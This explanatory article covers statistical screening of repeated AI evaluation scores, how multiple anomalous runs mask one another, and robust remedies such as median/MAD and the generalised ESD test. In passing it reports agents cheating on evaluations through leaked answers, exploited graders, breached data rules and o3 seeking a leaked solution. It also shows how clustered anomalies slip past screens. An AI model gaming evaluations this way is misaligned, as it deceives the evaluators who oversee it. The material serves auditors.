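# Masking in AI evaluation audits: how anomalous runs hide one another from outlier screens

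## What does it mean to screen repeated evaluation runs for anomalous scores?

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks with a scoring procedure, which developers and outside testers use to measure what an AI system can do. Many evaluations now test agents, which are language models that call tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter in a loop until they finish a task or reach a limit. A run is one complete execution of an evaluation, or of one task in it, by one AI system under fixed settings. Testers often repeat a run many times. An auditor who receives the batch of scores may search it for runs that do not fit the rest, because an oddly high score can come from cheating or leaked answers, and an oddly low one from a technical fault. Statisticians have worked on tests for such outliers for about 200 years. The most familiar tests, called single-case screens, compare each run separately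 with the centre and spread of the batch. They can fail when several runs are anomalous at once, which is known as masking.

### Why identical runs get different scores

A score is anomalous only relative to the spread of ordinary runs, and that spread can be wide. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat et al., 2026) ran one agent 23 times, with the same settings, on LiveMCPBench, a benchmark of 95 tasks to be solved with software tools. The agent passed 69.4% of the tasks on average, but its worst run passed 55 (57.9%) and its best passed 73 (76.8%). The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a run from the average, was 5.4 percentage points.

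Chance alone would produce much of this spread. If an agent passes each of 95 tasks independently with probability 0.694, the standard deviation of its score is √(0.694 × 0.306 / 95), or 4.7 points. This is the most that independent tasks with this average pass rate could produce, because tasks that the agent always passes or always fails add no variation. The observed 5.4 points is therefore weak evidence that something also raised or lowered results across whole runs, though a standard deviation estimated from 23 runs is itself uncertain by about 15%.

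Chance affects a run at several points. A language model writes its output in tokens (words or pieces of words) and usually draws each one at random from the likely candidates. Testers can switch off this draw by setting the temperature parameter to zero, but outputs still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that a server processes requests from many users in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects the order in which the processor adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which can be enough to change a token.

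Small differences between an agent's runs grow as the runs proceed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, with ten runs of each configuration. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. The best and worst runs of a configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and some standard deviations exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. Scoring can also add variation. In LiveMCPBench, a language model writes new criteria for each task in each run and then judges whether the agent met them, so the 5.4 points include inconsistency from both the agent and the judge.

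The spread differs a great deal between evaluations. Five repeats of one configuration on *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. Of its 32 test points, 15 passed every time and one failed every time, so all the variation came from the other 16. On *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents make programs run faster, the standard deviation of an agent's overall score across three runs was between 0.6 and 3.9 points. The same agent's reward on a single task varied more, by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average, because it isn't averaged across tasks. Three or five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but the differences between evaluations are large enough to matter. A score five points below the average is unremarkable on LiveMCPBench but would be more than five standard deviations out on AgentLens. An auditor therefore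 can't use the same point threshold for every evaluation, and usually has to estimate the normal spread from the same batch of runs that is being screened.

### Why auditors start from the scores

The direct way to learn what happened in a run is to read its transcript, the record of what the AI system did, but this is slow. The experts who checked 496 task transcripts for Vaghasiya and colleagues needed 89 hours, or nearly 11 minutes each. At that pace, the 2,185 transcripts from the 23 LiveMCPBench runs would take almost 400 hours. Transcripts of longer tasks can be too long for any human team to read. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, report that some evaluation runs reach 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task. They built AI scanners to read the transcripts instead. The scanners found real flaws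 in five widely used benchmarks but missed others, and their accuracy varied with the benchmark and the kind of flaw.

Every run already has a score. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and several partner organisations, suggests using scores to choose which transcripts to read. Its candidates include very high and very low scores, near-misses at the pass mark, and tasks on which repeated attempts disagree. Screening scores cannot replace reading transcripts, because the same pass can come from an agent that understood a bug or one that copied an existing fix, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues.

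### The three usual screens

Write the scores of a batch of *n* runs as $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The mean, the standard deviation and the z-score of run *i* are

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}, \qquad z_i = \frac{x_i-\bar{x}}{s}.$$

The z-score is the number of standard deviations between a run's score and the mean. The residual is the run's score minus the score a fitted model predicts. With no other information, the best simple prediction for every run is the mean, so the residual is $x_i-\bar{x}$. If the auditor knows more about each run, such as its time budget, a regression can give each run its own prediction.

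**The three-standard-deviation rule** flags run *i* when $|z_i| > 3$. For the 23 LiveMCPBench runs, the limits are 53.2% and 85.6%. The worst run has a z-score of −2.1 and the best 1.4, so the rule flags no runs. An average run passes 66 tasks and could gain 15 more passes by illegitimate means without exceeding the upper limit.

The threshold of three comes from the normal distribution, in which a value lies three or more standard deviations above the mean with probability 0.00135. The chance that at least one value lies that high grows with the number of runs. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, a manual for quality-control engineers, calculate it as 5.3% for 40 ordinary values and 12.6% for 100. They recommend such rules only for labelling values that merit investigation, and they consider the z-score a poor tool even for that. An extreme score inflates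 the standard deviation used to calculate its own z-score, so no z-score can exceed $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ runs. This ceiling is 2.85 for ten runs, so the rule cannot flag any score in a set of ten or fewer.

**Grubbs's test** deals with both the size of the batch and the ceiling. Its statistic is the largest z-score in the batch, ignoring signs:

$$G = \frac{\max_i |x_i-\bar{x}|}{s}.$$

The threshold depends on *n* and on the false-alarm rate α that the auditor accepts for the batch as a whole. The auditor concludes that the most extreme score is an outlier when

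$$G > \frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\frac{t^2}{n-2+t^2}},$$

where *t* is the value that a t distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom exceeds with probability $\alpha/(2n)$. (The t distribution is a relative of the normal with heavier tails, which allow for the uncertainty in *s*.) At α = 5% and 23 runs the threshold is about 2.78, so the worst LiveMCPBench run, at 2.1, still passes as ordinary.

*Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, a handbook page from the US standards institute NIST, includes an example that shows the test's advantage over the fixed rule. Seven of eight measurements of a uranium isotope lie between 199.31 and 202.18, and the eighth is 245.57. The eighth has a z-score of 2.47, almost the highest possible with eight values, so the three-standard-deviation rule misses it. The one-sided Grubbs test has a threshold of 2.03 and catches it.

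**The leave-one-out score** removes the ceiling in another way. The auditor sets run *i* aside, computes the mean and standard deviation of the remaining runs, and measures run *i* against those:

$$d_i = \frac{x_i-\bar{x}_{(-i)}}{s_{(-i)}}.$$

The subscript (−*i*) means "without run *i*". A common cut-off is again 3. In the isotope example, the stray measurement now scores about 37 because it no longer inflates the spread. The worst LiveMCPBench run's score changes only from −2.1 to about −2.5.

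However, the gain is smaller than it looks, because the leave-one-out score increases with the size of the ordinary z-score, so both rank the runs in a batch in the same order. Grubbs's threshold also derives from the leave-one-out score, because for scores from a single normal distribution, $d_i$ divided by $\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$ follows the t distribution in the formula above. Switching from one of these screens to another therefore changes only how extreme a score must be to be flagged.

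All three screens also assume that the ordinary scores are roughly normally distributed, and all three are safe only if at most one score is bad. Grubbs's test makes the single-outlier assumption explicit, since its alternative hypothesis is that there is exactly one outlier. NIST advises anyone who suspects more than one to use a different test. The three-standard-deviation rule makes the assumption implicitly. The auditor treats the batch's mean and standard deviation as those of ordinary runs, and one bad score in a large batch changes them little. Leaving out the run under examination keeps that run from distorting the comparison, but any other bad run stays in the comparison group.

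### Anomalous runs and violations

An anomalous run is a run whose score came from a different process than the ordinary runs. Several kinds of process are common:

- **Leaked answers.** A solution or a hidden test is within the agent's reach, and the agent passes without doing the intended work.
- **Exploited graders.** An agent earns a pass through a flaw in the scoring and leaves the task undone.
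- **Harness faults.** The software and machines that host the evaluation break down. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, an account of the company's own tests, such errors at first caused as many as 6% of tasks to fail, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.
- **Changed endpoints.** Testers reach a hosted model through an address, the endpoint, and the provider can alter what runs behind it without notice.

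These causes differ in how visible they are. In Anthropic's tests, the most generous allowance of memory and processing power raised scores by 6 points over the strictest, which on LiveMCPBench would be about one standard deviation. A changed endpoint may have a much smaller effect. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) studied a model whose operator had stored some of its internal numbers at lower precision to save cost. Accuracy fell by 0.79%, and they could establish the loss only by comparing the two versions question by question. No screen of total scores would detect so small a drop when scores vary by several points between runs. Screens also miss any fault that affects every run equally, however large, because they compare runs only with one another.

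A violation, unlike an anomaly, is a run that broke the evaluation's rules, as its code or transcript shows, whatever its score. An honest run that loses a tenth of its tasks to a crashed server is anomalous but not a violation. An honest run with a streak of luck is neither anomalous nor a violation, though a screen may flag it. Breaking the rules does not always raise a run's score. Kirgis and colleagues list a case in which o3, an OpenAI model, looked for a leaked solution and failed to find it.

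Statisticians encountered the same gap between faulty and outlying values long before AI. Iglewicz and Hoaglin describe a made-up sample of 20 measurements, four of them wrong because an instrument was set incorrectly. One of the four, 17.64, is a clear outlier. The other three lie between 7.36 and 7.92, among the good values, and can't be identified as faulty from the numbers alone.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured the overlap between rule-breaking and high scores among AI agents. Their agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and the score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The researchers checked the code from all 312 runs of their main study for breaches of two data rules and read every suspected breach. Ten runs had broken a rule, including the seven with the highest scores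 in the study, so an auditor who started with the top scores would have found those seven first. But two of the other three scored below the best compliant run, and the third scored 0.7116, below the starting program's 0.7148.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also tried a simple check that flags a run if its best score on the practice data exceeds its score on hidden data by more than 0.03. This check would have thrown out two compliant runs and missed two that had trained on prohibited data.

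## How do several anomalous scores hide one another?

A second anomalous run pulls the mean towards the first and, more importantly, widens the spread until both look normal. In a batch of ordinary size, two or three such runs can go undetected by all three screens, and making their scores more extreme doesn't necessarily get them flagged.

### Two anomalies in a batch of ten

Suppose eight ordinary runs of an evaluation score 60, 60, 61, 61, 62, 62, 63 and 63. Their mean is 61.5 and their standard deviation is 1.2. In a ninth run the agent finds leaked answers and scores 75. The mean rises to 63 and the standard deviation to 4.64, so the ninth run has a z-score of 12 / 4.64, or 2.59. The tables in Grubbs (1974), *Procedures for Detecting Outlying Observations in Samples*, give a two-sided 5% limit of 2.215 for nine values, so Grubbs's test flags the run.

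In a tenth run, the agent finds the same answers and scores 76. The mean is now 64.3, and the squared deviations from it add up to 324.1, of which the two anomalous runs contribute 251.4. Dividing the total by nine and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 6.0. The run that scored 76 has a z-score of 11.7 / 6.0, or 1.95, and the run that scored 75 has a z-score of 1.78. The limit for ten values is 2.290, so the test flags neither run.

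| Batch | Mean | Standard deviation | Largest z-score | Grubbs's limit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary runs | 61.5 | 1.20 | 1.26 | 2.126 | None |
| With 75 added | 63.0 | 4.64 | 2.59 | 2.215 | 75 |
| With 75 and 76 added | 64.3 | 6.00 | 1.95 | 2.290 | None |

The anomalous scores hide one another more by inflating the standard deviation than by shifting the mean. If the auditor kept the distorted mean of 64.3 but divided by the undistorted standard deviation of 1.2, the run that scored 76 would have a z-score of 9.8.

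GraphPad's *The problem of masking*, a help page for statistical software, gives an example. Grubbs's test flags one outlier in a list of 11 values, with a z-score of 2.80 against a limit of 2.35. Adding a second outlier of the same size raises the standard deviation from 33 to 42. The z-score drops to 2.06, below the limit of 2.41 for 12 values, so the test flags neither outlier.

### Why larger anomalies do not help

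It may seem that a sufficiently extreme pair of scores would have to stand out. To see why it need not, let *k* of *n* runs score the same amount Δ above the others, and let Δ be so large that the differences among the ordinary runs are negligible. The batch mean then lies kΔ/n above the ordinary runs, and each anomalous run lies (n−k)Δ/n above the mean. The squared deviations add up to

$$k\left(\frac{(n-k)\Delta}{n}\right)^2+(n-k)\left(\frac{k\Delta}{n}\right)^2=\frac{k(n-k)}{n}\,\Delta^2.$$

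Dividing by $n-1$ and taking the square root gives the standard deviation. The z-score of each anomalous run is therefore

$$z=\frac{(n-k)\Delta/n}{\Delta\sqrt{k(n-k)/\big(n(n-1)\big)}}=\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(n-k)}{nk}}.$$

The displacement Δ cancels out because it increases both the standard deviation and the distance from the mean in the same proportion. Ordinary variation makes the standard deviation slightly larger, so real z-scores approach this value but never reach it. With *k* = 1, the formula gives $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$, the ceiling for any single score.

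In a batch of ten runs, an anomalous score can be at most 2.85 standard deviations from the mean if it is the only one, 1.90 if there are two equal anomalies and 1.45 if there are three. Only the first figure exceeds Grubbs's limit of 2.290, so the test cannot flag two equal anomalies in ten runs, whether both scored 76 or 1,000. With Grubbs's two-sided 5% limits, it can flag two equal anomalies only in a batch of at least 17 runs.

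In a large batch, $(n-1)/n$ is close to 1 and the ceiling depends almost entirely on the share *p* of runs that are anomalous:

$$z\approx\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

At *p* = 10% this ceiling equals 3, so the three-standard-deviation rule flags none of a group of equal anomalies once they make up 10% of the runs. In a batch of 100, nine such runs can each be at most 3.16 standard deviations from the mean, and ten can be at most 2.98. Grubbs's test fails with slightly fewer anomalies because its threshold rises with batch size. For 100 runs the threshold is 3.383, and eight equal anomalies stay below it.

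The rule weakens well before the share reaches 10%. If the ordinary runs have a standard deviation of σ, an anomalous run in a large batch has a z-score of

$$z=\frac{(1-p)\Delta}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+p(1-p)\Delta^2}}.$$

Setting this equal to 3 and solving for Δ gives the displacement at which the rule begins to flag the group:

| Share of runs that are anomalous | Displacement needed, in ordinary standard deviations |
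|---|---|
| Close to 0% | 3.0 |
| 2% | 3.4 |
| 5% | 4.4 |
| 8% | 7.0 |
| 9% | 9.9 |
| 10% | No displacement is enough |

Evaluation scores also have a maximum, so anomalous runs may be unable to score far enough from the rest to be flagged. Take a batch of 23 runs in which the ordinary runs have the same mean (69.4%) and standard deviation (5.4 points) as the LiveMCPBench runs. If one run has a perfect score, its z-score is 3.5, and both the three-standard-deviation rule and Grubbs's test flag it. If two runs have perfect scores, each has a z-score of 2.74. This is below Grubbs's limit of 2.78, so neither screen flags them.

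### Anomalies that differ are easier to catch

The ceiling applies to each anomalous run's z-score only when the anomalous runs have equal scores. When their scores differ, it limits the group's average z-score, so the most extreme run can exceed it. The run that scored 76 therefore reached a z-score of 1.95, although the ceiling for two equal anomalies is 1.90.

Larger differences between scores can prevent masking. Grubbs's test flags a single anomalous run among eight ordinary ones if it scores at least 67 (in whole points). If the batch also contains a run that scored 75, the test flags the other anomalous run only if it scores at least 82. With a score of 82, the auditor would find both, because once the higher-scoring run is removed, the run that scored 75 is again the only anomaly among nine and has its earlier z-score of 2.59.

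Anomalies on opposite sides of the ordinary runs hide each other somewhat less than anomalies on the same side. They still inflate the standard deviation, but they pull the mean in opposite directions. Grubbs's test needs a batch of at least 14 runs to flag a pair on opposite sides that are equally distant from the ordinary runs, and at least 17 to flag a pair on the same side.

The worst case is therefore a group of runs with nearly the same unusual score. Al Shiha and Yang, who studied tests for multiple outliers, likewise say that masking usually arises when outliers of similar size form subgroups. One leaked answer key could produce such a group if every run that used it gained about the same number of points.

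### Why leaving one run out fails

When the run that scored 75 is the only anomaly, its comparison group is the eight ordinary runs and its leave-one-out score is 13.5 / 1.195, or 11.3. In the batch of ten, the comparison group for the run that scored 76 still includes the run that scored 75. That group has a mean of 63 and a standard deviation of 4.64, so the leave-one-out score is 2.80. The run that scored 75 has a leave-one-out score of 2.40, and both scores are below the usual cut-off of 3.

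If the auditor set both runs aside, they would score 12.1 and 11.3 against the remaining eight. But the auditor would first have to suspect the pair, and neither run looks suspicious on its own.

Fieller's (1976) doctoral thesis, *Some Problems Related to the Rejection of Outlying Observations*, explains why masking needs at least two outliers. The ordinary z-score and the leave-one-out score are equivalent, so a single outlier's effect on the standard deviation does not matter once the threshold allows for it. A second outlier inflates the standard deviation even when the first is left out.

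The derivation above, repeated for the comparison group of $n-1$ runs, gives the ceiling on the leave-one-out score when *k* is two or more:

$$d=\sqrt{\frac{(n-2)(n-k)}{(n-1)(k-1)}}.$$

The leave-one-out score has no upper limit when a batch contains only one anomaly. In a batch of ten runs, its maximum is 2.67 with two equal anomalies and 1.76 with three. In a batch of 100, the score can still exceed 3 when ten runs are anomalous but not when eleven are, which is exactly one more anomalous run than the plain z-score can handle. The gain is the same in the batch of 23, where two perfect scores have leave-one-out scores of 3.5 and exceed the cut-off, but three have scores of 2.7 and do not.

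### Why removing outliers one at a time stops too soon

An auditor can also repeat Grubbs's test, removing the most extreme run each time the test flags one and recalculating the mean and standard deviation, until it flags nothing. This catches both anomalous runs when they score 75 and 82, but if the scores are 75 and 76, the first test flags neither run because the larger z-score is 1.95, below the limit of 2.290.

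The batch still contains enough information to catch the pair. If the auditor removed the run that scored 76 despite its unremarkable z-score, the z-score of the run that scored 75 would rise to 2.59, above the limit of 2.215. The procedure fails because it stops at the first run it doesn't flag.

NIST's *Generalized ESD Test for Outliers*, another handbook page, shows this with 54 values from a 1983 paper by the statistician Bernard Rosner. The largest value, 6.01, has a z-score of 3.118, only 0.04 below the 5% limit of 3.158, so repeated use of Grubbs's test would stop there and report no outliers. After 6.01 is removed, the next value, 5.42, is also below its limit. But after both are removed, 5.34 has a z-score of 3.179, which exceeds its limit of 3.143. The generalised ESD test, which Rosner designed for this problem, always continues to a number of removals chosen in advance, and it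 reports all three values as outliers. NIST also notes that a plot of the data casts doubt on the assumption of a normal distribution, so a long upper tail could explain the three values.

Removing points one at a time can work well if it isn't stopped early. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) looked for small groups of points whose removal would reverse the result of a regression. Adding up the effects of removing each point separately could miss such groups because of masking. The only method they compared that passed all their tests was to remove the most influential point, refit the regression and repeat.

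Fieller points out that one-at-a-time removal may also reject an unreasonable number of values if the data come from a distribution with heavier tails than the normal. One can construct samples of any size in which it rejects all but two values.

### How statisticians came to the problem

In 1935 William R. Thompson proposed a test that compares each value with the mean and standard deviation of its own sample. Most earlier tests had assumed that the true standard deviation was known, and users who substituted an estimate from the sample no longer knew how often they would reject a good value. Thompson's test let them set that rate exactly.

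A year later, Pearson and Chandra Sekar (1936), in *The Efficiency of Statistical Tools and a Criterion for the Rejection of Outlying Observations*, asked how well Thompson's test would find real outliers. They drew up five small samples that each seemed, by eye, to contain outliers. The test found an outlier only in the sample that had just one.

They explained the failures by working out the largest values the test statistic can take. For two equal outliers on the same side, the limit is √((N−2)/2) in a sample of *N*. This is the two-anomaly ceiling derived above, apart from a small difference in how they defined the standard deviation. They also considered the arrangements most favourable to the test, which have outliers on both sides. Even then, at a false-alarm rate of one rejection per ten samples, the test cannot reject two values in a sample of fewer than 11, three in fewer than 22,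 or four in fewer than 32.

Pearson and Chandra Sekar warned that the test could be quite ineffective with more than one outlier, particularly in samples of no more than 30 or 40. A larger sample helps only if the number of outliers doesn't grow in proportion. Four equal anomalous scores in 40 runs can be at most 2.96 standard deviations from the mean, so the three-standard-deviation rule misses them, as it does ten in 100.

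They also considered repeated testing, and noted that even with obvious outliers the process "may never get started at all". A test designed for exactly two outliers on the same side would do better, but it would not suit two on opposite sides. They compared the statistician to a carpenter called to an unknown job with only one tool. They thought choosing the test after looking at the data would not solve the problem, because almost every sample has some feature that looks exceptional to someone searching for one.

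Grubbs, in *Sample Criteria for Testing Outlying Observations* (1950), supplied such a specialised tool for the two largest values. The test divides the sum of squared deviations without the two suspects by the sum with them, using the appropriate mean each time:

$$\frac{S^2_{n-1,n}}{S^2}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n-2}(x_{(i)}-\bar{x}_{n-1,n})^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_{(i)}-\bar{x})^2}.$$

Here $x_{(1)},\dots,x_{(n)}$ are the scores in increasing order and $\bar{x}_{n-1,n}$ is the mean without the largest two. A small ratio means that the two largest scores account for most of the variation. For the ten runs, the sum of squared deviations is 324.1 with 75 and 76 included and 10 without them, so the ratio is 0.031. This is below the 5% limit of 0.2305, so the test rejects both scores. Statisticians call a test of several values together a block test.

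An artillery example in Grubbs's 1974 report shows masking. Eight projectiles fired under the same conditions travelled between 4,420 and 4,838 yards. The two shortest shots, at 4,420 and 4,549 yards, had yawed excessively in flight. The shortest is 1.96 standard deviations below the mean, within the one-sided 5% limit of 2.03, so the test for a single outlier misses it. The block test of both shots gives a ratio of 0.054 and rejects them at the 1% level. Grubbs also advises against repeatedly using tests for one or two outliers, because other anomalous values may mask the ones being tested.

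By the 1970s, statisticians were studying masking directly. Tietjen and Moore (1972) described it by name and extended Grubbs's approach to any chosen number of suspected outliers, on one or both sides of the data. Hawkins (1973), in *Repeated testing for outliers*, derived formulas for how much masking reduces the chance of detection when an analyst repeats a single-outlier test.

### Swamping, the opposite error

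Block tests introduced a new difficulty because the analyst has to decide how many values to test. Testing for too few outliers can lead to masking, as NIST notes in its software documentation. Testing for too many can lead to what Fieller identified in a thesis as swamping, where anomalous runs make an ordinary run look anomalous.

The nine-run batch, with 75 as its only anomaly, shows how this happens. Suppose the auditor suspects two cheating runs and applies the block test to the two highest scores, 75 and 63. The sum of squared deviations is 172 with them and 7.4 without them, so the ratio is 0.043. This is below the limit of 0.0489 for the very strict 0.1% level, so the test rejects both runs, even though the run that scored 63 is honest and the test keeps another honest run with the same score. Almost all of the reduction in the sum comes from removing 75.

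Single-case screens are much less prone to swamping when anomalies are a minority, because the inflated spread makes ordinary runs look less extreme. In the ten-run example, the lowest score, 60, was 1.26 standard deviations from the mean without the two anomalous runs and 0.72 with them.

In real data it can be hard to tell whether a block test has caught a masked outlier or swamped a good value. Grubbs discusses 15 errors in measurements of Venus that Lieutenant Herndon made in 1846. The two extremes are −1.40 and 1.01. A test of one value at a time rejects −1.40, whose absolute z-score of 2.57 is above the limit of 2.41. It then keeps 1.01, whose score of 2.22 is below the new limit of 2.37. Tietjen and Moore's block test rejects both values, because their ratio of 0.292 is below the limit of 0.317. −1.40 can't have masked 1.01 in the single test, because it had already been removed, so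 the block test may have rejected a good measurement because it was tested together with a bad one. Grubbs would probably still have rejected both, since the block test has a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% and two single tests in a row do not.

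## Which screens still work when several scores are anomalous?

Single-case screens fail because the anomalous runs affect the mean and standard deviation used to judge them. An auditor can instead use estimates that a minority of runs can barely change, remove all the suspect runs before judging any of them, or calculate the expected spread from the number of questions in the evaluation. In the ten-run example, with scores of 60, 60, 61, 61, 62, 62, 63, 63, 75 and 76, all three methods flag the runs that scored 75 and 76.

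### Median and MAD

The simplest remedy replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the MAD, the median absolute deviation. The fifth and sixth of the ten scores are both 62, so the median is 62. The distances from it, in increasing order, are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 13 and 14, and their median is 1. In normal data, half of the values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so multiplying by 1/0.6745, or 1.4826, makes the MAD comparable with a standard deviation. The result is 1.48 points, fairly close to the 1.20 of the eight ordinary runs alone. The robust z-score is

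$$z^*_i=\frac{x_i-\operatorname{med}(x)}{1.4826\,\operatorname{med}_j|x_j-\operatorname{med}(x)|}.$$

The runs that scored 75 and 76 have robust z-scores of 8.8 and 9.4, while those of the ordinary runs are all within 1.35 of zero. Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest a cut-off of 3.5, which flags only the two anomalous runs. If the last run had scored 1,000, the median and MAD would have been the same, and its robust z-score would have been 633. A more extreme anomaly is therefore easier to catch, which was not true of the ordinary z-score. The screen still needs precautions against false alarms and against a MAD of zero, which occurs when more than half of the runs have the same score.

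### How many bad runs an estimate can withstand

The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong. *Robust Statistics*, a set of lecture slides by Rousseeuw (2019), defines it as *m/n*, where *m* is the fewest of the *n* values an adversary must replace to push the estimate beyond any limit. Replacing one value is enough for the mean or the standard deviation, so their breakdown point is 1/*n*, which approaches zero in large batches. The median's breakdown point is about 50%, because the median stays within the range of the ordinary scores as long as they are a majority.

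The breakdown point of a scale estimate is the smallest share of anomalous runs that can make the estimate grow without limit or shrink to zero. For the MAD, it is about 50%. For the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, it is only 25%, because a quarter of the runs, all on one side, can move one of those percentiles arbitrarily far. No estimate that shifts and stretches along with the data can do better than 50%, because beyond that point it is impossible to tell from the scores alone which group is the ordinary one.

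Below the breakdown point, bad runs still distort the estimates, though by a limited amount. Suppose the ordinary scores in a very large batch are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and a share *p* of the runs have the same much higher score. The median *m* and the unscaled MAD *d* then satisfy

$$(1-p)\,\Phi(m)=\tfrac12,\qquad (1-p)\,[\Phi(m+d)-\Phi(m-d)]=\tfrac12,$$

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal value lies below *x*. The first equation gives the largest shift that a share *p* of bad values can cause in the median, a formula that Rousseeuw also gives. The screen flags the group once its displacement exceeds *m* + 3.5 × 1.4826*d*. The table compares this with the three-standard-deviation rule. The rule's figure at 5% is slightly below the 4.4 calculated earlier, because here the anomalous runs all have exactly the same score.

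| Share of runs that are anomalous | Displacement needed, mean and standard deviation | Displacement needed, median and MAD |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 5% | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 10% | None is enough | 4.1 |
| 20% | None is enough | 5.2 |
| 30% | None is enough | 7.0 |
| 40% | None is enough | 11.0 |

On LiveMCPBench, a perfect score is 5.7 standard deviations above the average. By this calculation, a screen based on the median and MAD would flag a group of perfect scores if they made up less than about 23% of the batch, which means up to five runs in a batch of 23. The three-standard-deviation rule and Grubbs's test could flag one perfect score but not two.

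A robust centre can still be wrong if most runs share an error. Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini (2026), in *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition*, asked a language model the same questions about ingredients many times, took the median of the answers and used the MAD to measure agreement. On a reference set of 30 ingredients, the medians alone had a typical error of 31.9% in the nutrient ratios. Checking the answers for nutritional consistency and repairing failures with web searches reduced this error to 10.1%. Answers from one model share its mistakes, so close agreement between them does not show that they are accurate.

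### More precise scales

When no run is anomalous, the MAD is less precise than the standard deviation. Its efficiency for normally distributed scores is 37%, so a MAD from 100 runs is about as precise as a standard deviation from 37. With 23 runs, the standard deviation is uncertain by about 15% and the MAD by about 25%. An auditor who relies on the MAD may therefore use a scale that is much too small or too large.

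Rousseeuw and Christophe Croux proposed two alternatives in 1993. Both use the distances between pairs of runs:

$$S_n=1.1926\,\operatorname{med}_i\,\operatorname{med}_j|x_i-x_j|,\qquad Q_n=2.22\,\{|x_i-x_j|;\ i<j\}_{(k)}.$$

To compute S<sub>n</sub>, the auditor finds each run's median distance to the runs in the batch, then takes the median of those medians. To compute Q<sub>n</sub>, the auditor sorts the distances between all pairs of runs and takes the *k*-th smallest, where *k* = *h*(*h*−1)/2 and *h* is half the number of runs, rounded down, plus one. The *k*-th distance is roughly a quarter of the way up the list. Both results are multiplied by constants so that they match the standard deviation when the data are normal.

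S<sub>n</sub> has an efficiency of 58% and Q<sub>n</sub> of 82%, and both keep the 50% breakdown point. With Q<sub>n</sub>, the uncertainty in the estimated spread for 23 runs would be about 17%, little more than with the standard deviation. NIST also notes that the MAD implicitly assumes symmetry, because it measures distances from a central value. S<sub>n</sub> and Q<sub>n</sub> are calculated without one, although the screen still measures each score's distance from the median.

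In the ten-run example, the median distance is 1 for the runs that scored 61 or 62, 2 for those that scored 60 or 63, and 13 and 14 for the anomalous runs. The median of these is 2, so S<sub>n</sub> is 2.4 points. The 15th smallest of the 45 distances between pairs of runs is 1, so Q<sub>n</sub> is 2.2 points before the small-sample correction that software usually applies. The anomalous runs lie 5.5 and 5.9 times S<sub>n</sub> from the median, or 5.9 and 6.3 times Q<sub>n</sub>, well beyond the cut-off of 3.5.

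### The generalised ESD test

Rosner's generalised ESD test keeps the mean and standard deviation but delays the decision until it has removed every suspect. ESD stands for "extreme Studentized deviate", another name for the largest z-score. NIST describes the procedure:

1. Choose the largest number *r* of anomalous runs to test for, and a false-alarm rate α.
2. Find the largest z-score in the batch, ignoring signs. Call it $R_1$ and remove that run.
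3. Recalculate the mean and standard deviation, find the new largest z-score $R_2$, and remove that run. Continue until *r* runs are gone, however ordinary they look.
4. Compare each $R_i$ with its own limit

$$\lambda_i=\frac{(n-i)\,t}{\sqrt{(n-i-1+t^2)(n-i+1)}},$$

where *t* is the value that a t distribution with $n-i-1$ degrees of freedom exceeds with probability $\alpha/(2(n-i+1))$.

5. Find the largest *i* for which $R_i>\lambda_i$. The first *i* runs removed are the outliers.

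For the ten-run example, with *r* = 3 and α = 5%, the results are:

| Step | Score removed | Statistic | Limit | Exceeds limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 1.95 | 2.290 | No |
| 2 | 75 | 2.59 | 2.215 | Yes |
| 3 | 60 or 63 (tied) | 1.26 | 2.126 | No |

The last statistic to exceed its limit is the second, so the test flags the first two runs removed. Each $\lambda_i$ is Grubbs's limit for the number of runs still in the batch, so the procedure differs from repeated Grubbs's tests only in not stopping early.

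The limits are approximations, which in Rosner's simulations were very accurate for 25 or more values and reasonably accurate for 15 or more. *Rosner's Outlier Test*, guidance from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for users of its sampling software, sets the minimum at 25. The ten-run batch is too small for the 5% false-alarm rate to be dependable, and the 23 LiveMCPBench runs fall between the minimums of 15 and 25.

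The auditor must also choose *r*. If it is too low, masking returns. With *r* = 1, the procedure is Grubbs's test and flags neither run. NIST's software documentation page *Extreme Studentized Deviate Test* suggests setting *r* a little high when in doubt. In the example, *r* = 4 would add a fourth statistic of 1.54, which is below its limit of 2.020, so the result would not change.

The choice of α can matter more. In the earlier example with 54 values, the test finds three outliers at the 5% level but none at 2.5%, because every statistic is then below its limit.

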